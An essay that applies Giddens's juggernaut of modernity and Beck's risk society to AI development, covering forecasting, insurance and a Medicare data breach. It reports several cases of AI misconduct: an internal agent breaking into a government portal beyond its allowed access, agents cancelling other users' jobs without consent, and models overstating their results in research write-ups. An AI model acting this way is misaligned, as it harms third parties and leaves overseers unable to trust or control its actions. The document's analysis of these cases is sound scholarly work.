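# Giddens's Juggernaut of Modernity and Manufactured Risk, Applied to AI Development

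## Modernity as a runaway engine

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens used the phrase "juggernaut of modernity" to describe modern society as a huge runaway engine that people can steer to some degree but never fully control. The image comes from *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), which grew out of lectures he gave at Stanford in 1988. Giddens, born in 1938, taught at Cambridge, directed the London School of Economics from 1997 to 2003 and entered the House of Lords in 2004. Edge's *Anthony Giddens* calls him the most widely read and cited social theorist of his generation. He also wrote about manufactured risk, the danger created by human knowledge and technology, and scholars of artificial intelligence have used that idea far more often than the juggernaut.

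Giddens uses "modernity" to mean the forms of social life that arose in Europe from about the seventeenth century and then spread across most of the world. He insists that they broke with earlier forms. Modern societies change faster than earlier ones did, the changes reach nearly the whole planet, and some modern institutions, such as the nation-state, have no real ancestor. Apparent continuity can mislead, since a modern city may stand on the site of an old one but run on quite different principles.

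Giddens was also arguing with contemporaries who thought the West had already passed into "post-modernity". He agreed that many people felt they were living among events that nobody fully understands or controls, but he attributed this feeling to modern institutions spreading further and having deeper effects than before.

### What sets the engine moving

Giddens traces the restlessness of modern life to three connected sources, of which the separation of time and space is the least obvious. Before the modern period, most people told the time by local markers and natural events, so "when" depended on "where". The mechanical clock, which began to reach ordinary people in the late eighteenth century at the earliest, measured time in uniform units that belonged to no particular place. Common calendars and standard time zones followed slowly, and even in the later nineteenth century, regions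 within a single state usually kept different times. World maps similarly showed the globe without privileging any one place. Once people could treat time and space as uniform dimensions, they could recombine them as they liked. A train timetable, for example, fixes both when and where each train will be, which lets a railway coordinate passengers and freight over great distances.

The timetable gives a first hint of disembedding, Giddens's word for the lifting of social relations out of local settings so that they work across great distances of space and time. Money does this by letting people who will never meet trade with one another, and by letting one of them pay later. Expert systems, the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise people's surroundings, do it too. Giddens uses his own house as an example. He climbs the stairs without fear, although he knows that the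 structure could in principle collapse and knows very little of what the architect and the builder knew. When he drives, he relies on the people who designed his car and on others who laid out the roads and set the traffic lights.

Giddens classes money and expert systems as abstract systems and argues that they depend on trust. He defines this trust as confidence in a system's reliability that rests on faith in principles one does not know. The faith has some basis, since the systems usually work and regulators license machines and oversee manufacturers. But the regulators are experts too, so relying on them still requires trust in expertise one lacks. Much of this trust is not freely chosen. Someone who dislikes fluoridated water can buy bottled water, but refusing piped water altogether would be extreme, and leaving the money economy would mean living in self-sufficient poverty.

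No one can master more than a few small parts of modern knowledge, so everyone, experts included, is a lay person in most fields. A surgeon on an aircraft relies on the pilots' expertise like any other passenger. Few people who switch on a light could explain where the current comes from or what electricity is. Giddens does not think this leaves people helpless, because they continually regain some expertise. For example, a householder whose heating engineers repeatedly fail to fix her boiler may learn how it works and repair it herself.

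That remedy doesn't work when the experts disagree. Giddens gives the example of cyclamate, an artificial sweetener that the US Food and Drug Administration classed as safe until about 1970, then banned from food after studies found cancers in rats. In 1984 a committee of the same agency concluded that it did not cause cancer. A year later the National Academy of Sciences called it unsafe in combination with saccharin, though probably harmless alone. Shoppers had no way to tell who was right but still had to choose what to drink.

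The remaining source of dynamism is reflexivity. People constantly revise social practices in light of new knowledge about them, and the revisions change what that knowledge described. Giddens's everyday example is marriage. A couple considering marriage today know that divorce rates are high. They may decide against it, or marry and settle first who owns what, and either choice becomes part of the pattern that later couples will read about. Economics works the same way. Writers of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries developed terms such as "capital" and "investment" to describe a new kind of economy, and anyone with a savings account now acts on a practical grasp of them. Tradition alone can no longer justify a practice, and the knowledge that replaces tradition may itself need revising. This feedback is one reason Giddens thinks control over modernity will stay partial.

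Reflexivity makes modern life dynamic and unstable, and disembedding spreads both effects across the world. Giddens concludes that this is why modern life feels more like riding a careering juggernaut than riding in a well-driven car.

Time-space separation, disembedding and reflexivity are conditions that made modern institutions possible. The institutions themselves fall into four clusters, which Giddens calls the institutional dimensions of modernity:

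- Capitalism is production for competitive markets, with private owners of capital on one side and wage workers without property on the other.
- Industrialism is the use of machines and inanimate power to make goods, and it includes microelectronics as much as steam.
- Surveillance is the supervision of populations, which modern states carry out mostly through their control of information.
- Military power is control of the means of violence, which the modern state monopolises within its borders and which industry has transformed.

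Earlier sociologists tended to identify one driving force behind modernity. Marx chose capitalism, Durkheim the industrial division of labour, and Weber the spread of rational calculation and bureaucracy. Giddens instead describes several dimensions that reinforce one another. Competition between firms drives constant technical innovation, industry arms the military, and state surveillance keeps order at home, so the armed forces are mostly directed at external threats. If he is right, removing one dimension would not stop modernity, since a society that abolished capitalism would still have industry, state surveillance and an army.

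### The juggernaut passage

Late in the book, Giddens describes modernity as "a runaway engine of enormous power" that human beings can collectively drive to some extent. It also threatens to rush out of their control and could tear itself apart. Giddens doesn't specify what "to some extent" means, so the phrase could describe a lot of control or very little. He admits in his preface that a book this short cannot defend all its claims exhaustively, and he supports them mostly with history and everyday examples.

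Giddens writes that the juggernaut crushes those who resist it. He names no victims in the passage, but other parts of the book suggest some. The combined economic, administrative and military strength of modern states made Western expansion look irresistible to the societies in its way, and a person who tries to live without money ends up in poverty.

The juggernaut's course sometimes seems steady, then swerves in ways Giddens says nobody can foresee. His best evidence is how much the founders of sociology missed. Marx, Durkheim and Weber all saw that industrial labour would degrade many workers, but they wrote little about large-scale environmental destruction. They also thought despotism was mainly in the past, a few decades before fascism and Stalinism. Giddens adds that social thinkers of their time could not have foreseen nuclear weapons, but concedes in a footnote that H. G. Wells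 did, in a novel he wrote in 1914. Giddens's claim that nobody can foresee these turns is therefore too strong, although Wells's foresight did not change modernity's course.

Giddens also says that riding the juggernaut can often be exhilarating and full of hope. He thinks modern institutions have given people far greater chances of a secure and rewarding life than any earlier system could. The image is easy to mistake for a prophecy of doom, and people who quote only the runaway engine tend to leave out this hopeful side.

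Giddens argues that people will never completely control the juggernaut's path or pace so long as the institutions of modernity last. This still leaves room for a good deal of steering, and he ties the limit to modern institutions. He thinks a different order is possible beyond them, and his method for working towards it, utopian realism, is to imagine better futures that existing institutions could bring about. He also argues that people will never feel entirely safe, because they face high-consequence risks, which threaten very large numbers of people even where the probability is low or unknown. Basic confidence that the world will go on, which he calls ontological security, has to coexist with dread.

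Giddens explains in a footnote that "juggernaut" comes from the Hindi Jagannath, "lord of the world", a title of the god Krishna. Each year worshippers took an idol of the god through the streets on a huge car, and Giddens reports that followers "are said to have" thrown themselves under its wheels. He is right to be cautious, because although European travellers had repeated the story since the Middle Ages, sceptics have attributed any deaths to accidents in the crush. Giddens also changes the legend, since his juggernaut runs over people who stand in its way rather than devotees who chose to go under its wheels.

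Giddens offers the juggernaut as a replacement for two older pictures of modern life. One is Weber's, in which rational organisation confines people in a steel-hard cage and spontaneity survives only at the edges. Giddens finds this picture powerful but exaggerated. Rigid bureaucracy is far from universal, and even large organisations leave people some autonomy, which a small group with closed opinions and direct sanctions may deny them. The cage is also a static image, so it doesn't fit a society that changes too fast for its members to keep up.

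Marx sees modern society as a monster that its makers can tame. Because people created it, they can control it, by replacing the arbitrary workings of the market with planned provision for human need. Giddens answers Marx less directly than he answers Weber. He denies that history has an overall direction, or that it supplies a class, such as Marx's proletariat, whose victory would free everyone. He also treats capitalism as only one of the four dimensions of modernity. But his deepest disagreement is with Marx's premise. Reflexivity means that people's knowledge of their society keeps changing it, so they may be unable to control it even though they made it.

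Giddens partly withdraws the image of the juggernaut, writing that it is "not all of one piece" and that talk of a single path breaks down. Modernity contains opposing influences, which often have the same cause. Modern transport scatters families but also makes it easy for them to visit. The redevelopment that demolishes one old neighbourhood for office towers often accompanies the revival of another. This is better sociology than the metaphor alone, though it weakens the metaphor. If modernity has no single engine, one has to ask separately whether each part is out of control.

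### Runaway World

Nine years later Giddens brought the theme to a wider public in the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, and published them as *Runaway World* (1999). The five lectures covered globalisation, risk, tradition, the family and democracy. He had already defined globalisation in 1990 as the intensification of worldwide social relations, so that distant and local events shape each other. Now he emphasised communication. In a conversation with the website Edge, he rejected the view that globalisation is mainly about markets and dated the turning point to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the first effective communications satellite made instant contact between continents possible. He argued that the Soviet Union declined largely because it could not compete in the kind of society that followed. Shirtliff (2001), in a review also titled *Runaway World*, reports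 that Giddens credited global forces with the fall of apartheid and the revival of local cultural identities as well. These are broad claims to make about one set of causes in a book of about a hundred pages.

The lectures are more persuasive on what has happened to familiar institutions. Giddens argued that nations and families keep their old names but have changed inside and no longer fit the tasks people expect of them. In *Runaway World by Anthony Gidden*, Thompson (2016) summarises his view that the nation-state, the family and religion can no longer give people the security they once did, or clear rules about how to act. In government, for example, parliaments and ministries took shape when rulers knew far more than the people they ruled, and Giddens thought the old methods fail once citizens live in the same information environment as those in power.

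Giddens's conclusion about control is firmer in tone than in 1990, though he still concedes that people will never be masters of their own history. He wrote that they "can and must find ways of bringing our runaway world to heel". To do this, he proposed more democracy, both within states and above them, with the European Union as the model because its members give up part of their sovereignty. Shirtliff accepted that the effects of globalisation go well beyond trade, but thought that Giddens addressed only the edges of the problem. He complained that Giddens hardly mentions corporate power, and doubted that anyone could tame the runaway world without confronting the people who profit from it. The complaint is especially fair to make of Giddens because his earlier book had made capitalism one of the four dimensions of modernity and had traced constant technical innovation to competition between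 firms.

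## Why control is only partial, and what AI adds

Near the end of *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens asks why the spread of reason since the Enlightenment has not produced a world that people can predict and control. He gives six causes: design faults, operator failure, unintended consequences, the reflexivity of social knowledge, unequal power and conflicting values. Some of these can be corrected much more fully than others.

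Design faults, which make a system fail to do what its makers intended or cause unwanted side effects, are the easiest to fix. Giddens (1991), in *As conseqüências da modernidade*, the Brazilian translation of the book, calls them very common but sees no reason in principle why people could not eliminate them from systems that work on the natural world, such as power stations. He finds social systems harder. People respond to the rules of a tax office or a school, so changing the rules to fix a fault may also change the behaviour they were meant to fit.

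Operator failure happens when the people running a system make mistakes, however good the design. Giddens thinks training and discipline can make it very rare but cannot eliminate it while humans are involved. His example is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which he blames on a mistake in operating the emergency shutdown systems. He adds that risk calculations, such as comparisons of the deaths from different ways of generating power, cannot really account for such mistakes.

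Both points need some correction. Engineers had been including rough estimates of human error rates in nuclear risk assessments since the 1970s. And in 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group revised its account of Chernobyl, putting much more weight on the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly speed up the reaction as they went in. The operators did make mistakes, but a better-designed reactor would have withstood them. In practice it can be hard to separate design faults from operator failure.

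Giddens gives most weight to unintended consequences and reflexivity. However good a system and its operators are, nobody can fully predict what will happen once it runs alongside other systems and other people's activities. Complexity is part of the reason, but he thinks unintended consequences would persist even if someone could turn the whole world into a single designed system. This is because of reflexivity, meaning that whatever people learned about the system would change it. Reflexivity reaches the natural world as well, because learning more physics changes the technology people build, though not the laws of physics.

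Giddens adds unequal power and conflicting values to the list because he doesn't believe that humanity agrees on where it wants to go. Better engineering would not help here, since a faultless system can still serve some people at the expense of others. He also argues that factual knowledge alone cannot settle which values should win. He makes an exception for high-consequence risks, because he thinks everyone has an interest in minimising them. That is easier to accept for nuclear war than for AI, where people still disagree about how great the danger is.

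### The Medicare breach

Giddens was writing with nuclear power and the world economy in mind, so applying his causes to AI means extending them. A case from June 2026 is a useful test of that extension. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, broke into an Australian government website while OpenAI was using the agent internally. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

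OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. The known damage was therefore small, and the case is interesting mainly because it shows how little control anyone had.

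The portal had a security weakness, which is an ordinary design fault. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, was hardening its systems within days of reading about the problem. The agent's behaviour is harder to classify. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it chose its second target itself, so in Giddens's terms it was doing the operator's job. He thought operator failure would last as long as humans were involved. Handing the job to software does not turn operator failure into a design fault that engineers can find and remove, because an agent's conduct comes largely from training, and nobody can inspect a trained model for a tendency to break into websites as an engineer might examine a control rod.

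The institutions then failed too, by being slow to pass on what they knew. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email.

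The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and conceded that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Stronger safeguards on the agent and prompt reporting address separate failures, so neither could have substituted for the other.

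The breach was also an unintended consequence, in the sense that nobody had asked for a break-in. It happened when an agent working on a research task without its usual restrictions came across a vulnerable website that OpenAI had not built and did not run. But a sceptic could fairly object that letting such an agent reach live websites was an obvious hazard. Nobody could have predicted a breach of this portal on that morning, but OpenAI could have foreseen that one of its agents might do something similar.

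### Many agents, one resource

The Medicare case involved a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines what happens when many people each have their own. It uses 77 simulated scenarios in which several users want things from the same limited resource, run with up to five leading models. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served every user. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The models could easily do the individual tasks, so a performance gap between the two arrangements would point to poor coordination.

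One group of scenarios concerned a laboratory's overnight computing budget. Between four and sixteen researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs, and the budget could not cover them all. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use, and the budget was 100 million. Elsewhere the agents shared a queue for merging software changes before a release deadline, or the calendar of a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse as teams in all three:

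| Shared resource | What counts as success | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

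In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see the message when it committed in only 47 to 67% of cases. Messaging did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they could not message each other and 69.5% when they could, though they shared the patients' notes in both cases.

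No user had asked for an idle agent or an unread message, so these count as unintended consequences in Giddens's sense, but several could be fixed. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator on the computing budget, but the largest teams did not. Three extra instructions about booking raised the Opus 5 clinic teams to 95.3%. A check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 bookings, while simply running them again fixed 46%.

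Much of what looked like an unavoidable result of complexity therefore came from design faults that nobody had found yet. This only partly weakens the study as support for Giddens. Each setting needed a different repair, and people found the repairs by running the same scenarios many times and reading the records. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that there may be no lead agent when people's agents meet without anyone having planned it.

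The experiment also shows why Giddens treats conflicting aims as a separate problem. Four researchers wanted nearly three times the available budget, so no plan could satisfy them all. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and the Chinese model Qwen often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Opus 5 agents never did this. (An AI judge decided whether a job's owner had consented, and its verdicts were not checked against human ones.) Which agents someone would choose depends on whether they care more about finished work or consent, so the score, which counts only finished work, is not enough to decide between them.

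### Warnings that helped to start companies

Reflexivity has had an odder effect on AI, where warnings about the dangers of advanced systems helped lead to the founding of some of the companies that now build them.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that machines much more capable than people could escape human control, with disastrous results. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended the book in a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had been giving similar warnings. Altman wrote that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he would rather someone other than Google did it first.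 The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and several others had announced in December 2015.

Altman went further in 2023, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, with helping the London laboratory DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic has a similar history. Its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that a company worried about the dangers of AI has good reason to build powerful models, because some safety research needs them.

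The warnings' influence is easy to overstate. The founders also had scientific ambitions, investors hoped for profits, and Google was already spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic when he praised Yudkowsky, but his 2015 email is harder to discount because he wrote it privately, before there was a company to defend. The warnings changed the situation they described, as in Giddens's example of marriage and the divorce rate. They described a technology that a few organisations might build carelessly, and people who believed them started more organisations to build it, which made the race more crowded.

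Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI was part of the process too. In *The contradictions of digital modernity*, O'Hara (2018) argues that businesses and governments act on the story of inexorable digital progress and so help to make it come true. He traces this through the British enthusiasm for "disruption", which a public research funder listed among its aims, apparently without asking whether disruption was a good thing. O'Hara mentions the juggernaut in a parenthesis, as an image of modernisation that people experience as natural and unstoppable. Journalists who call AI a juggernaut usually mean much the same, that it is enormous and hard to stop. Both uses leave out the steering, and with it Giddens's reasons for thinking that control is partial rather than absent. If O'Hara is right about how such stories work, this omission is harmful, because people who think steering is impossible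 are less likely to try it.

### An engine that helps to build itself

Giddens thought that the juggernaut's course would keep surprising people, and the poor record of recent AI forecasts is consistent with this. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and the superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, were furthest off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was already $100 billion in July. AI experts did better, though their forecasts were still too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

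These errors differ somewhat from the swerves Giddens had in mind. Most forecasters expected progress, but nearly all underestimated its speed, and they could learn to correct such a consistent error. Company leaders expected slightly too much progress. They know their own plans and have the money to carry them out, so their accuracy may come as much from power as from insight.

The speed may come partly from machines doing research, which Giddens did not describe. In his account, people do the innovating. Machines have helped to make other machines since the Industrial Revolution, but people did the research. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Such a machine would be an engine that adds to its own power. The evidence on how close AI has come to this is mixed.

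OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that in October, agents inside the company completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

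AI models have done much less well at inventing something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could devise a training method as good as a recent one developed by human researchers, without having seen it. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

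The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. Agents can now do a good deal of the work in AI research once a person has decided what needs doing, but they are much weaker at finding new ideas, which limits how much they can speed up research. If agents took over half the work on a project and did it instantly, the other half would take as long as before, and the project would finish at most twice as fast. But with a success rate that doubles in seven months, there is little reason to assume the limit will stay where it is. For now, AI is helping to build its successors under the direction of people, who still supply most of the ideas.

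Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, which may matter more for control than the scores do. In Giddens's account, reflexivity depends on people finding out what their inventions are doing and changing course. A researcher who hands both the experiments and the report to a model has to trust it much as an airline passenger trusts the pilot, even though the researcher is supposed to be the expert.

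## Manufactured risk, Beck's risk society and AI

Airline passengers can rely on decades of accident statistics, but users of a new AI model have no comparable record. Giddens made this kind of difference central to his theory of risk, which he explained in a 1998 lecture to lawyers at the London School of Economics. The published version, *Risk and Responsibility* (1999), starts by separating risk from danger. Medieval life was dangerous, but people took plagues and bad harvests as given, or as God's will. The idea of risk appears only when people hope to control the future and begin to weigh what might go wrong. Giddens doubts that any traditional culture had a notion of risk, which is too sweeping, since merchants in Genoa were already insuring ships in the 1340s.

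Giddens takes the term "risk society" from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. In his account, such a society need not be more dangerous than earlier ones, but its members worry more about the future and about safety, and they have more decisions to make. He adds that risk has an attractive side, because people admire explorers and entrepreneurs who take risks and succeed.

Giddens divides risk into two kinds. External risks strike individuals unexpectedly, but often enough across a population for an insurer to predict the total. Governments built welfare states to insure against risks of this kind, such as sickness and unemployment. Manufactured risk comes from human development, above all from science and technology, and people have little past experience of it. They often don't know what the risks are, let alone how probable they are. He thinks the balance shifted some time in the second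 half of the twentieth century, when people began to worry less about natural hazards and more about how they had changed nature.

This definition combines human origin with lack of experience, but a risk can have one without the other. Cars are entirely human-made, yet insurers price motor accidents easily because there are so many of them. A new virus may come from nature, and nobody can price its risk in advance. Lack of experience makes a risk hard to calculate, and experience can accumulate. This matters for AI because it causes some harms thousands of times a day, which provides experience to calculate from, but might cause others only once.

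### Scaremongering and cover-ups

Giddens thinks manufactured risk puts officials in an inescapable bind. If they take a danger seriously, they have to publicise it, and if little then happens, people accuse them of scaremongering. If they play it down and are wrong, people accuse them of a cover-up. His main example is BSE, or mad cow disease, where the British government cited scientists to support its view that the risk was small. When he gave the lecture, nobody knew how many people would fall ill, and some scientists feared hundreds of thousands of deaths. The human form of the disease has since killed fewer than 200 people in Britain, so both the ministers' reassurances and the worst forecasts were wrong.

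A successful warning is easy to mistake for a false one. If a frightening campaign about AIDS persuades people to change their behaviour, and the disease then spreads less than experts predicted, the campaign looks alarmist.

OpenAI has faced both accusations. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many researchers accused it of hype. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented harm or whether there was no harm to prevent. In the Medicare case, the complaint was that the company had spoken up too late.

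The precautionary principle, a popular answer to uncertainty, holds that governments should act against a possible danger even while the science is unsettled. Giddens traces it to German environmental debates of the 1980s. Several continental countries acted against acid rain then, while Britain cited the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason to do nothing. Giddens has some sympathy with the principle but doubts that it can serve as a general rule, because nobody can work out the balance of benefits and dangers in advance. Holding back a technology may do more harm than allowing it, so boldness is sometimes the better course.

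He prefers a narrower version, in which companies think through a product's whole life before they release it. His example is the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation whose owners had not properly considered how to dispose of it. The same rule would suit AI models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because a developer cannot recall copies that others have made.

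### Dangers that nobody can demonstrate

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens had already argued that the greater a danger is, the less anyone can demonstrate it beforehand, because a clear demonstration would be the catastrophe itself. For example, nobody can be sure that nuclear deterrence works, because the only conclusive test is a war that proves it has failed. Hiroshima and Chernobyl give some sense of what could happen, but they don't show whether something far worse is possible.

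Giddens thought this made the greatest dangers feel unreal. He quotes a novel in which a woman at a dinner party says she is afraid of nuclear war, and another guest asks whether her fear is a metaphor for all the others.

The argument also applies to the fear that advanced AI could escape human control. Researchers can watch a model misbehave in a simulated company, but a sceptic can always reply that the simulation was artificial. The objection is reasonable, because a danger that nobody can demonstrate may not exist, and the argument alone cannot separate real threats from invented ones. Researchers can still study the steps that a catastrophe would require and assess how likely each one is, much as engineers estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown.

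### What insurers can price

External risk suits insurers because they can estimate total losses without knowing who will suffer them. Suppose a house worth £200,000 has a 0.1% chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost, or £200. If 100,000 owners each pay £200, the insurer collects £20 million, enough to cover the 100 or so fires it should expect. As long as the fires are independent, the number will fall between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20. The insurer can add a margin for bad years and expenses.

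Suppose a new technology might cause a loss of £1 billion. An optimistic expert puts the yearly chance at one in a million, a pessimistic one puts it at one in a hundred, and there are no past cases to show who is closer. The optimist's expected loss is £1,000 a year and the pessimist's is £10 million. Averaging their probabilities gives about £5 million, but almost all of that comes from the pessimist's estimate, so the answer still depends on how much the insurer trusts that one guess.

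When many customers depend on a single AI model, selling more policies doesn't make an insurer safer, as it does with fire insurance, even if the insurer knows the probability of a loss exactly. Suppose 100,000 firms each face a 0.1% yearly chance of losing £200,000, just as the householders did, but a fault in the model they share would hit them all at once. The expected loss is still £200 per firm, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes £20 billion in the remaining year, which is a thousand times its annual premiums. Insuring more firms would only increase that payout.

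Real firms would not all fail together, but even slight dependence makes the average loss much less predictable. If σ is the standard deviation of one customer's loss and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the average loss across n customers has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). In this example σ is about £6,300. When losses are independent, the average typically varies by about £20 around the expected £200. With a correlation of only 0.01, it varies by about £630, and adding more customers barely reduces this.

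In 1990 Giddens pointed out that a household with oil-fired heating and no fireplace is vulnerable to changes in the oil price, as all such households discovered at the same time in 1973. Software can fail just as widely. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Beck's risk society

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) used insurance to test whether a society had entered a new age. His *Risk Society* came out in German in 1986, the year of Chernobyl, and in English in 1992. Its opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), sets out the main argument. Industrial societies had quarrelled mainly over how to divide wealth. Beck expected them to quarrel more and more over how to divide risks as hunger receded in the West and industrial hazards grew. Many of these risks, such as radiation and pesticide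 residues, are invisible, so people know of them only through experts, and whoever defines a risk gains power.

Beck argued that ordinary insurance could not cover the new dangers. Nobody could privately insure a nuclear power station, he wrote, because the victims of an accident might include people born years later and far away. Sørensen (2018), in *Ulrich Beck*, places such incalculable and uninsurable risks at the centre of Beck's theory. In his later lecture *Living in the world risk society* (2006), Beck added that compensation makes no sense when damage is irreversible, so governments turn to prevention, even against dangers that nobody has proved to exist.

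Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for the way blame disappears in a complex society. The 1986 chapter gives the example of poisoned farmland. Farmers spread the chemicals because they have to compete to survive, chemical companies make them, the authorities license them, and scientists supply the evidence for the licences. All of them contribute to the poisoning, but none has to answer for it. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck explains that such societies do assign responsibilities, but spread them so widely across science, business and politics that the result amounts to impunity. Giddens accepts the idea but adds that the result may be too much blame instead of too little, because people sue when they no longer agree on who is responsible for what. He gives the example of being held liable when a visitor slips on his garden path.

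AI can easily produce situations like that of the farmland. A hospital may buy a diagnostic tool from a company that built it on another company's model, which was trained on data that thousands of strangers wrote. The Medicare breach is a poor example of this, though, because a single company ran the agent and apologised for what it did.

Giddens and Beck both call the present stage of modernity "reflexive modernisation". Giddens stresses knowledge, which changes society as people act on it, while Beck stresses society's collision with its own side effects, which can begin before anyone knows about them. The coolants called CFCs, one of Beck's examples, show the difference. Manufacturers had been using them for more than forty years when two chemists suggested in 1974 that they were destroying the ozone layer. The collision Beck describes was already well under way by then, whereas reflexivity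 in Giddens's sense began with the discovery. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, so science helped to remove a danger it had created, but neither theory gives much attention to such successes.

### Insuring AI

Insurers began to treat AI as a separate danger in 2025. That November the *Financial Times* reported that the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to do so yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

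Insurers also have reason to fear that their existing policies might cover risks they did not foresee. Giddens discusses Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which suffered huge losses partly because scientists discovered that asbestos was dangerous. Its members had insured businesses for decades without allowing for that danger.

Meanwhile, other insurers were starting to sell AI cover. In 2025, several at Lloyd's began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when a tool such as a chatbot performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Everyday errors are suited to insurance because they are frequent and usually cost little. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

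The actuary Michael Fackler calls the availability of insurance a good indicator of whether a risk is known, and notes that an insurer with years of claims data can easily calculate a premium. On this view, some of the exclusions may be temporary. Insurers earlier excluded data breaches from many general policies, and a separate cyber insurance market developed to cover them.

Insurers have also covered risks that Beck's theory suggests they should avoid. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that the American insurance system compensated the losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 reasonably well. Insurers and the government then redesigned the market so that terrorism cover could continue in many places, though some customers lost out. Even nuclear plants have private insurance, up to a limit. But Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements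 to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, judge this cover inadequate for the largest accidents and note that governments usually bear the top layer of losses, which amounts to a subsidy for the industry.

Beck's later wording allows for this, since he wrote that the new threats were no longer insurable "in their ultimate effects". This makes his test harder to fail but also more useful, because it helps identify where private cover stops and who pays beyond that point. Private insurers are taking on the small, frequent losses from AI. If a widely used model failed everywhere at once, its users and taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost.

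AI may also weaken insurance by predicting too well. In *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk*, Kusche (2023) points out that pooling risk works because nobody knows who will have an accident. If machine learning could identify those people in advance, their premiums would become unaffordable and everyone else would have less reason to share the cost. She reports that car insurers have so far used driving data to refine their existing categories of driver instead of abandoning them.

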